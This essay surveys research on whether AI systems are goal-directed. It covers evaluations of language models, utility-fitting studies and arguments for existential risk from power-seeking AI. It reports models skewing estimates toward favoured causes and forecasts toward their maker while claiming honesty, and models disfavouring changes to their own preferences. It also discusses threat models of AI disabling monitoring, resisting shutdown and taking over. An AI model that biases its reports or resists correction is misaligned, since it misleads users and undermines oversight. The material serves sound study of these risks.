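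To test whether goals are visible in a network's weights, researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The results were no better than chance. But this is weak evidence about systems that pursue goals in the world, because the tasks were to sort data points into two groups and the networks had no environment to influence.

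Some newer work, including *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), combines internal and external criteria. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a graded scale for purpose, part of a test that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. At level 0, a system has no representation of a goal and only reacts. At level 1, it can restate a goal, but people can easily redirect it. At level 2, it keeps to a goal within a single context or over a short period.

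*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, treats the mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as an open problem. One candidate is the utility maximizer, and the other is an active predictor, whose goal is a probability distribution. Researchers can already measure an AI system's time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which it succeeds about half the time, without first defining a goal.

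## What have tests of present AI systems found?

Recent tests of goal-directedness mostly use large language models. These models produce text, and they can act when a program carries out the commands they write. Some tests give a model a goal and measure how well the model pursues it, while others check whether the model has preferences that nobody asked it to have.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

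A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these cases apart. They tested each model's skills one at a time, worked out how well it would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compared this with what it actually did:

Score = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of its skills − result of random choices)

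A model scores 1 if it uses all its relevant skills, even if those skills are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but its towers average only 16.2 cm, it has gained 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.67.

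Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

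The scores differed from raw performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower to a given design, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the design, so it got a lower score. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what its skills allowed.

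These tests cover only the goal stated in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following something else it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short. The models tested are also old. The experiment left out models that reason at length before acting because those models kept inventing the environment's replies.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model was given a text map of a grid and asked to reach a goal square one step at a time. About 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares), compared with about 79% on the largest (15 by 15). Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as "go right".

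The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

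Researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was blurry, but on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these moves must have matched by chance, though, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal.

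Another network predicted the model's coming moves from the same kind of activity. It got the next move right 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for a random guess. It got five moves in a row right only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. These results suggest that the activity contains information about future moves, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses this information to choose its moves. In preliminary experiments, changing the activity in a single layer didn't change them.

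### Choices that fit a utility function

In both experiments the goal came from the prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that the prompt didn't supply. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Then they looked for the utilities that best predicted these frequencies:

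P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent choices. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between two utilities into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Unlike the claim that some utility function fits any behaviour, this test can fail, because Mazeika and colleagues fixed the list of outcomes in advance. A model could have had circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a car, and a car to a parrot. If a model chose at random within every pair, a quarter of all triples would be circular, but for the largest models fewer than 1% were. The larger the model, the better the fitted utilities predicted choices that had not been used to fit them.

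The larger a model was, the closer the value it gave a lottery came to the average utility of the lottery's possible results. Larger models also tended to value a situation by what it was likely to lead to, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

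Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes. The evidence on power was more reassuring. More capable models more strongly disfavoured outcomes in which an AI had power through physical force. Models moderately favoured outcomes in which an AI had other kinds of power, but this preference didn't increase with capability.

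### How stable are the choices?

Some models react strongly to how a question is laid out. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) asked 59 versions of AI models to make arbitrary choices, such as picking one of the labels ZK, MP, RV and QT, listed in varying order. Grok 3 chose whichever label came first in 50 out of 50 answers, like Shah's agent that always picks option "A".

Mazeika and colleagues average a model's choices over both orders of the options, so their method would record a model that chooses by order alone as indifferent. Averaging is sensible for finding out which outcomes a model favours. But in a real decision the options come in only one order, and that order would determine the model's choice.

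Opinion surveys of AI models have a similar problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models' answers changed greatly when researchers altered a question's format without altering its meaning, either by reversing the order of the response scale or by asking for a number instead of the words it stood for.

Even when the format isn't the cause, a single utility function may be the wrong way to describe a model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats circular choices as a sign that a model contains several rankings. Bales's company board, with its circular majority votes, had the same structure.

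Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested prices instead of rankings in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They asked language models how much a particular person would pay for various items. If a model answers $30 for a pair of headphones and $20 for a lamp, it should also say that the person would pay $10 to swap the lamp for the headphones. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. The questions were about somebody else's preferences, so they don't test the model's own. But prices can conflict even when the items are ranked consistently, and choices that involve risk depend on how much more one outcome is valued than another.

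A model also doesn't have to act on its survey answers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, carry out the tasks they chose. Given a longer and a shorter version of the same task, the models were usually more likely to choose the shorter one if the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They nearly always preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective essay they write when they can write anything.

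Wang and colleagues confirmed that more capable models make fewer circular choices, at least when choosing which questions to answer. The correlation between capability and circularity was −0.67, and it weakened slightly to −0.60 when they excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the page. For choices among professional tasks, the correlation without such models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues still prefer the figures for all the models, arguing that circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Those figures are reasonable for judging whether the choices satisfy the axioms, but the filtered figures are a better guide to whether more capable models have more settled views about the tasks themselves.

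### Do the preferences guide action?

A model can have a stable dislike of alphabetical lists without doing anything to avoid them beyond choosing the shorter list when somebody offers it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether preferences motivate models by offering them prizes.

Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The utilities predicted about 94% of choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as saving a certain number of people or animals. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. A panel of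 other language models compared the two entries without seeing which outcome was attached to each.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model ranks highly | A prize it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

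The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Even with 1,000 human lives to save, the models didn't produce better work than with nothing at stake. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges could tell the difference.

The models did worse work when the prize was harmful, so they didn't ignore the prizes altogether, as they might have if they didn't believe in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking isn't evidence of a motive. They add that they couldn't afford to test the strongest models, and that preferences might matter in settings they didn't try.

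Tests using games have had mixed results. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' survey-style answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would end up with. How well they predicted the effects of those choices on a partner or a shared environment depended on the game and the model.

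There is also evidence that models' values affect what they do. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would send the money to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million in its reasoning, while insisting that it was giving its honest estimate.

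Most of the models Betley and colleagues tested showed some bias of this kind. In a more realistic test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, its maker, than if it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards their maker, OpenAI. In an exploratory experiment, models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

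The giraffe estimate resembles goal-directed behaviour on a very small scale, because the model kept revising until it got the result it favoured. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested did nothing similar for the prizes they preferred. One possible reason is that the bet was between a good cause and a bad one, while in most pairs of prizes both would save lives but differed in whose and how many. Harmful prizes did have an effect, which fits this explanation. Another possible reason is that the estimate itself decided where the money went, whereas a better essay only improved the chance of a prize. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

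Betley and colleagues caution that many of the effects they found are small, and that they developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude models first. They also don't assume that a model pursues the same values in every setting.

### Errors that vary from run to run

A different line of research asks what happens when models get things wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, divided errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same when a model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

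Error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and four systems answer it many times. With squared distance as the measure of error, their scores are:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 and 13 equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
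| 11 and 15 equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 9 and 11 equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last system is much the most accurate, but it has the highest possible error-incoherence, because what little error it makes is all variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (error-incoherence). This pattern also held among attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained only by harder questions making models reason for longer. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half had higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally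 accurate.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the share of errors due to variance fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or grew, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

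That conclusion drew sharp criticism on the forum LessWrong. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that Hägele and colleagues' paper, Twitter thread and blog post shift between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence", the blog post most of all. In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications. He said that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the same results could plausibly have an explanation unrelated to the models.

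A system can count as a hot mess under this definition even if it sometimes pursues a dangerous goal competently. Suppose an AI system skilfully tries to disable its monitoring in 1% of runs. Count each attempt as 1 and each harmless run as 0, with 0 as the right answer. The average is 0.01, so bias² is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is therefore 99%. Such a high share means that the system doesn't fail in the same way every time. To find out whether a given failure served a goal, somebody has to examine that run.

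### Several meanings of "coherence"

At least four properties are called "coherence", and arguments about AI can confuse them. The argument that AI will be dangerous because it will be coherent can treat satisfying the axioms as if it meant having long-range goals. The opposite argument can make the same mistake if it treats variation in a system's errors as proof that the system is incoherent, and therefore that it won't pursue a goal.

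| Meaning of "coherent" | What would count against it | Why it doesn't settle whether a system is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences satisfy the axioms | Circular choices among fixed outcomes | A robot that only twitches can satisfy them |
| Errors are the same in every run | Different mistakes on the same question | A broken calculator can make the same mistake every time |
| The system's parts work well together | Efforts that undo each other | A thermostat has few parts and wastes little effort |
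| The system can organize many steps toward one result | Losing track halfway through | The result may be whatever somebody asked for |

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A system that always chooses a parrot over a kayak, a kayak over a car and a car over a parrot is consistent from run to run, but it violates transitivity. A chess program that sometimes picks at random between two equally strong moves still plays to win, although it is less consistent.

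Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and other people ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Participants in the LessWrong discussion thought these judgments were about something real, and proposed that it was how well the parts of a system work together compared with how well they could. In that sense, a company may be more coherent with ten employees than with a hundred thousand, even though the larger company can do far more.

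One participant suggested calling this "relative coherence" and using "absolute coherence" for the ability to make many things work together at all. A worm may use its few abilities better than a human uses many, but humans are more dangerous to other animals. Low relative coherence is therefore weak evidence of safety. The same participant doubted that intelligent systems come to serve one purpose as they learn, because people get better at each of their projects without those projects coming to serve a common purpose.

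### Long tasks and lasting goals

The fourth meaning in the table is closest to what developers want to sell. Researchers often measure it by time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. AI agents can now complete programming jobs that take people many hours.

Finishing a long programming job is better evidence of steering than any survey answer. Nobody can plan such a job completely in advance, because some tests will fail and some files won't contain what the agent expected. An agent that finishes anyway must have noticed these obstacles and found ways past them. "It is trying to make the tests pass" would predict its behaviour well, so it would count as goal-directed on a definition like MacDermott and colleagues'. The finding that errors become less consistent over long sequences of actions is compatible with this, because that finding describes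 failed attempts without measuring how common they are.

But the goal of a long task usually comes from the user and ends with the task. A taxi driver who gets each passenger across the city despite closed roads and heavy traffic doesn't necessarily have a destination of their own. After watching the driver work for a day, we could predict that they will take the next passenger wherever the passenger asks to go.

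Evidence of a lasting goal would have to connect one task with another. If an agent working on a program on Monday left something in it that was useless for that job but helped with an aim it pursued on Thursday, "it does what users ask" would no longer be the best prediction of its behaviour. Recurring preferences don't establish such a connection. Claude's more favourable forecasts for Anthropic could add up over many conversations and so weakly push the world in one direction, but the same bias can produce each forecast separately, without a plan that carries over between conversations. To tell a bias from a goal, an experimenter could remove the agent's usual way of favouring the company, for example by having another system make the forecasts, and see whether the agent looks for a different way to help.

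## Which premises must a risk argument state, and what supports each?

We can't learn from tests of present AI systems whether future ones will carry aims of their own from one task to the next. An argument that relies on such aims must state as a premise that future systems will have them, and some arguments leave this out. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* comments on an argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that has only two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Neither premise mentions goals, so one person could accept the second because they expect a machine to compete with us for resources, and another because they expect an enormous accident.

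*Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles* quotes Ngo's case for concern, which has four premises. One is that superintelligent AIs "will be autonomous agents which pursue large-scale goals". Because this premise is stated explicitly, readers who doubt it can see where to object.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out a longer argument. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true:

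1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
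5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The first premise contains the claim about goals. A system engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models are good enough to show what it would gain from power over people and its surroundings. Such a system could predict about as well as a person could what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

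Carlsmith says thermostats, forest fires and randomly twitching robots don't count as planners, because they do nothing close enough to planning. Nor does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it chose its words to advance an objective. He avoids relying on utility maximization, and he doesn't require a planner's objectives to be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. Even so, he thought unclear concepts in this area were one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

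Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%, which leaves roughly 8% for the other five premises together, given the first. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Giving each premise its own probability lets a reader disagree with one and accept the rest. Someone who thinks the premise about incentives is half as likely as Carlsmith does, but otherwise agrees with him, would halve the total.

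*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) assesses, one at a time, claims that correspond to Carlsmith's premises, though some differ from his. Alongside his premise about strategic awareness, the review considers whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training. This knowledge is different from strategic awareness, because a system might know that it was being tested without understanding what it could gain from power over people.

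### Ngo's traits and Grace's doubt

Ngo thought utility functions were too broad to use for predicting how powerful AI would behave. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he listed six traits that make up goal-directed agency.

| Trait | What the system does | A case that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that leaves itself out |
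| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answerer limited to one type of plan |
| Consequentialism | Judges plans by their outcomes | A person who keeps a promise whatever it costs |
| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | An agent that cares only about the room it is in |
| Coherence | Works as a whole toward the plan it judges best | A person torn between two desires |
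| Flexibility | Changes its plan when circumstances change | An insect that repeats a fixed routine |

Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can score high on one and low on another. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Even a system with all six might never seek influence if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

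People expect AI to be goal-directed because goal-directed systems are useful, because training may produce them by accident, and because coherence arguments suggest that weak goals will grow stronger. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) pointed out that these reasons may support different properties, and that none of those properties is necessarily the drive to control everything, which would make most goals dangerous.

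A house-tidying machine could be built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could keep a house tidy very reliably, but it wouldn't search for strange new ways to make the house tidier. It also wouldn't tend to become more coherent, because none of its reflexes lead it to examine itself. Grace uses the term "weak pseudo-agents" for systems like this, which make some outcome much more likely without behaving much like utility maximizers.

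Buyers might prefer AI systems that fall well short of being utility maximizers. Grace observed that employers often want staff who follow the rules predictably rather than staff who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. If utility maximizers tend to do damage whenever their owners specify a goal slightly wrongly, developers have a commercial reason not to build anything close to one.

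The tidying machine is goal-directed in the substantive sense, because a machine that left the house dirty would not fit that description. But an argument that uses the substantive reading can still equivocate if it starts with a machine that tidies one house and ends with one that would take over the street to keep it tidy. Its premises therefore have to state how much of the world the machine steers.

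### An argument with the goals written in

The following version tries to do that:

1. Developers will build AI systems that choose actions for their long-run effects on the world.
2. Some of these systems will keep such aims outside training.
3. Some of the aims they keep will reach far enough to favour gaining resources or avoiding correction.
4. Some of those far-reaching aims will conflict with human interests.
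5. Some systems with conflicting aims will be capable enough to succeed.

If all five premises are true, some AI systems will gain resources or avoid correction in ways that harm humanity. "Favour" in the third premise has to mean favour on balance. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels, but whose higher priority is to stop when people tell it to, has a reason to avoid the off switch but a stronger reason to let people use it.

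To see how much depends on the substantive reading, replace each mention of an aim with the trivial reading.

| Premise | Trivial version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers will build systems that maximize some utility function | True of everything they could build |
| 2 | Outside training, the systems will still maximize some utility function | True even of a robot that delivers parcels in training and spins on the spot afterwards |
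| 3 | That function will favour gaining resources or avoiding correction | Doesn't follow, because a function that rewards spinning may favour neither |
| 4 | The function will rank some outcomes differently from people | True of harmless robots too, since a constant function ranks a flood level with a dry floor |
| 5 | The system will be capable enough to maximize the function | True automatically, because the spinning robot already gets the top score |

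Four of the five trivial premises are true of a robot that spins in a hallway, but the conclusion is false of it. The third premise is the only one about resources or correction, and the first two no longer support it. Someone could defend the third premise by pointing to a robot that hoards batteries, but then the hoarding would be the evidence, and the utility function would add no further support.

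Giving even one premise the trivial reading can break the argument. If only the second is read that way, the premises would allow a system that plans years ahead throughout training but stops planning once released. If only the fourth is, a system that guards its power supply to run a hospital would count as in conflict with us just because some function that fits its behaviour also ranks curtain colours.

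### Will developers build systems that aim at distant effects?

In a follow-up to his 2018 post, Shah gave an economic argument for expecting goal-directed AI. People want help with their goals, so they would naturally build systems that pursue goals. Such systems can also find methods that no person would have thought of, as AlphaGo did with a famous move in 2016. Carlsmith also put most weight on usefulness. Running a company or designing an experiment consists largely of choosing actions by predicting their results, so a system that can't do this has limited use. He added that developers may build planners even if customers don't ask for them, just as a furniture maker will sell flammable tables if flammable wood is the cheapest material.

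Recent statements are more direct. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, also in the supplement, adds that when some AI systems acted a bit lazy, the companies retrained them to push harder. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one participant granted that a system could become more capable without getting better at staying coherent over a long project, but thought this made no practical difference because the industry openly wants both.

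Events since 2022 have strengthened this premise. In 2022, Grace could imagine an economy where most demand was for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing any outcome. Companies now compete to sell agents that work through long jobs. But a job that lasts a day or a week requires planning only that far ahead, and the premise is about long-run effects.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler argued that people had borrowed the picture of a rational, utility-directed agent from an idealized model of human decision makers. He offered an alternative based on where AI systems come from and what they do, which treats them as services produced by research and development. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he described a service as a task that a system performs in bounded time with bounded resources.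 For example, a translation service is finished once it has translated the document.

Shah suggested a similar arrangement for open-ended work. A person decides each morning what an AI system should do, and the system plans no further than that evening. Together they might pursue a goal for years. Shah didn't claim that this was safe, and thought that very powerful planning over even one day probably wasn't safe.

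One reviewer of Drexler's report doubted that complex tasks divide so neatly, since even writing the review required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. Carlsmith raised a different problem, that bounded parts can add up to a planner. For example, four systems could replace a chief executive. One predicts how a plan will affect long-term earnings, another proposes plans that the first will rate highly, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. The combination tries to maximize earnings, although none of the four systems does so alone.

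Drexler's proposal therefore shows that the first premise could turn out false, provided that the limits apply to the whole arrangement. A person at one of the four stations might supply such a limit, but only if they could change the decision, and companies will be tempted to remove anyone who slows the system down. Carlsmith was wary of predicting that AI will need to plan wherever people do, because he thought predictions that AI must use the same abilities as humans for a given task have a poor record. He would be considerably reassured to find that planners weren't uniquely useful.

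### Does finishing long tasks involve wanting?

Soares gave a reason for expecting goals that doesn't depend on what customers ask for. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he said that an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, regardless of what was going on inside it.

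A system that turned to something new at every setback would never finish a long project, so one that does finish must keep returning to its original goal. Soares concluded that being good at long tasks and wanting are more or less the same thing, and called the connection almost tautological. He warned that a system that has become very good at removing obstacles to its plans will treat a person who tries to shut it down as another obstacle.

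His definition doesn't bring back the trivial reading, because it excludes an ordinary blender and a robot that twitches. Anyone can test for this kind of wanting by putting an obstacle in the system's way.

The step from wanting things to resisting shutdown is less secure. One commenter imagined repeatedly asking a language model how to get something, given the latest obstacles, while attached machinery carried out its advice. By Soares's definition this system wants things, because it keeps returning to its target. Yet the commenter thought the model didn't want anything in the sense that risk arguments require, since we could ask the same model to help switch the machinery off. Another commenter replied that a system that wants only what its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but would still count as wanting things.

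If so, a system can want things in Soares's sense and pose no threat to the people in charge of it. The connection between wanting and long tasks is nearly tautological if wanting means returning to whatever target the system currently has. The prediction about the off switch requires that the system also protect its target from people who might change it. An argument that uses one word for both properties equivocates much as the four-step argument about utility functions does, although it starts from a more substantial claim. An experimenter could tell the two properties apart by changing the instructions halfway through a task. A system with only the first property would switch to the new target without resistance.

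Soares suggested that protected targets might arise because a system could do well in training while pursuing something other than what its trainers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to want things like good food, warmth and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control. He admitted that he supported this claim with even less argument. Because it is about how training works, it belongs with the second and fourth premises.

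Some critics also doubted the link between long tasks and goal-directedness. One of Soares's examples was writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. One commenter predicted that AI systems would do this without goals that apply across situations. Another pointed out that foreshadowing is easy for anyone who decides on the ending first and adds the hints afterwards.

The 2025 book uses "want" in much the same sense, as its supplement explains in *Resources for Chapter 3*. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, criticizes the book for moving from the claim that AI behaves as though it wants things to the claim that it has preferences. That move is fine if "preferences" is only shorthand for steering, but it needs support when the preferences are about the system's own future, such as not being retrained.

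### Will the aims survive outside training?

Another page of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, explains why training might produce lasting aims. It describes a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out for the cricket. In one report, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while the wasp was inside, and she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He did this forty times, and she responded the same way each time. In another colony, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in.

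Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any process that selects for success, whether evolution or training, will tend to gradually favour systems that have knowledge of their surroundings and a habit of planning with it, because they can cope with more kinds of trouble. A driver with a map, for example, can plan a new route, while one who has only memorized directions can't. A system trained in this way would take both the knowledge and the habit of planning into situations that its trainers never tried.

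This is better evidence that an ability will survive than that an aim will, since a map is useful for getting anywhere. Ngo thought that aims might carry over too, because an intelligent system recognizes similarities between situations. An agent that has learned to value certain objects in a simulation may value their counterparts in the real world, and one that was always rewarded for gathering resources may come to want as many as possible.

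But Ngo also argued that agency is a set of abilities that training has to develop, and that intelligence alone won't produce it. The human visual system does very sophisticated work without much of a goal. A system trained mainly to answer questions might learn to answer ones that no human can and still lack most of Ngo's six traits. Shah noted in his follow-up that the reinforcement learning systems of the time mostly repeated what had worked before, and typically failed in situations unlike those in training. That evidence is old, and today's systems handle unfamiliar tasks much better, but a system could always do that without having a lasting goal.

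A related objection is that learned values depend on context. One critic on LessWrong argued that humans, animals and trained networks mostly carry out patterns of thought that were rewarded in the past, and that different situations bring out different patterns. On this view, nothing inside the system resembles a single fixed goal. The critic also denied that such a system would want to turn itself into a utility maximizer, and said they would refuse a pill that turned them into one.

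Someone replied that an agent that refuses the pill might still build a utility maximizer. People have changeable values, and they are now building AI systems of new designs. Another reader expected any sufficiently intelligent system to examine its conflicting influences and make them consistent to get more of what it wants. The critic answered that this assumed the conclusion. Grace had described how such an attempt could fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and lowers their value to that of pears, but its preferences are still circular.

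The objection weakens the second premise less when the contexts are broader. If a delivery robot hurries only in the corridors where it trained, it doesn't have that aim outside the building. But a robot that has learned "when something blocks the way to the target, find another way" can apply that pattern almost anywhere. Developers who train systems on thousands of different jobs are trying to produce broad patterns like this, though they could also try to make "do what the current user asks" one of them.

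### How far ahead do the aims reach?

An aim can survive training and still be too short-lived to justify gathering resources. Suppose a robot delivers 10 parcels an hour, and could spend two hours fetching a better motor that would let it deliver 12. Fetching the motor would increase its total deliveries only if its aim lasted more than 12 hours, including the two spent on the trip.

| Time until the aim ends | Deliveries without the motor | Deliveries with the motor |
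|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 80 | 72 |
| 12 hours | 120 | 120 |
| 40 hours | 400 | 456 |

The robot should fetch the motor if it cares about the whole week, but not if it cares only about today's eight-hour shift. Avoiding correction helps the robot meet its goal much sooner. If someone comes to switch it off an hour before the shift ends, and it spends five minutes dodging them, it can still deliver about nine more parcels. Short-term goals therefore protect better against hoarding than against resisting shutdown.

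Grace thought that short-term goals might be common. Someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess, for example, shouldn't spend that time raising money for a better coach. Most people plan a few years ahead but rarely a hundred, so there may be little demand for AI systems that do. Shah also saw a practical obstacle to training AI systems to pursue long-term goals. The simplest way to train an AI chief executive by reinforcement learning would be to let it run companies for years and learn from the results, which would take far too long.

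Ngo agreed that training tasks will be shorter and smaller than the tasks people care about, but he expected AIs to develop larger-scale goals than their training required. Evolution never selected humans for caring about events several centuries away, yet some people devote their lives to influencing them. He also expected researchers to encourage such goals deliberately, since an AI chief executive would need to compare the worldwide effects of its choices over years or decades.

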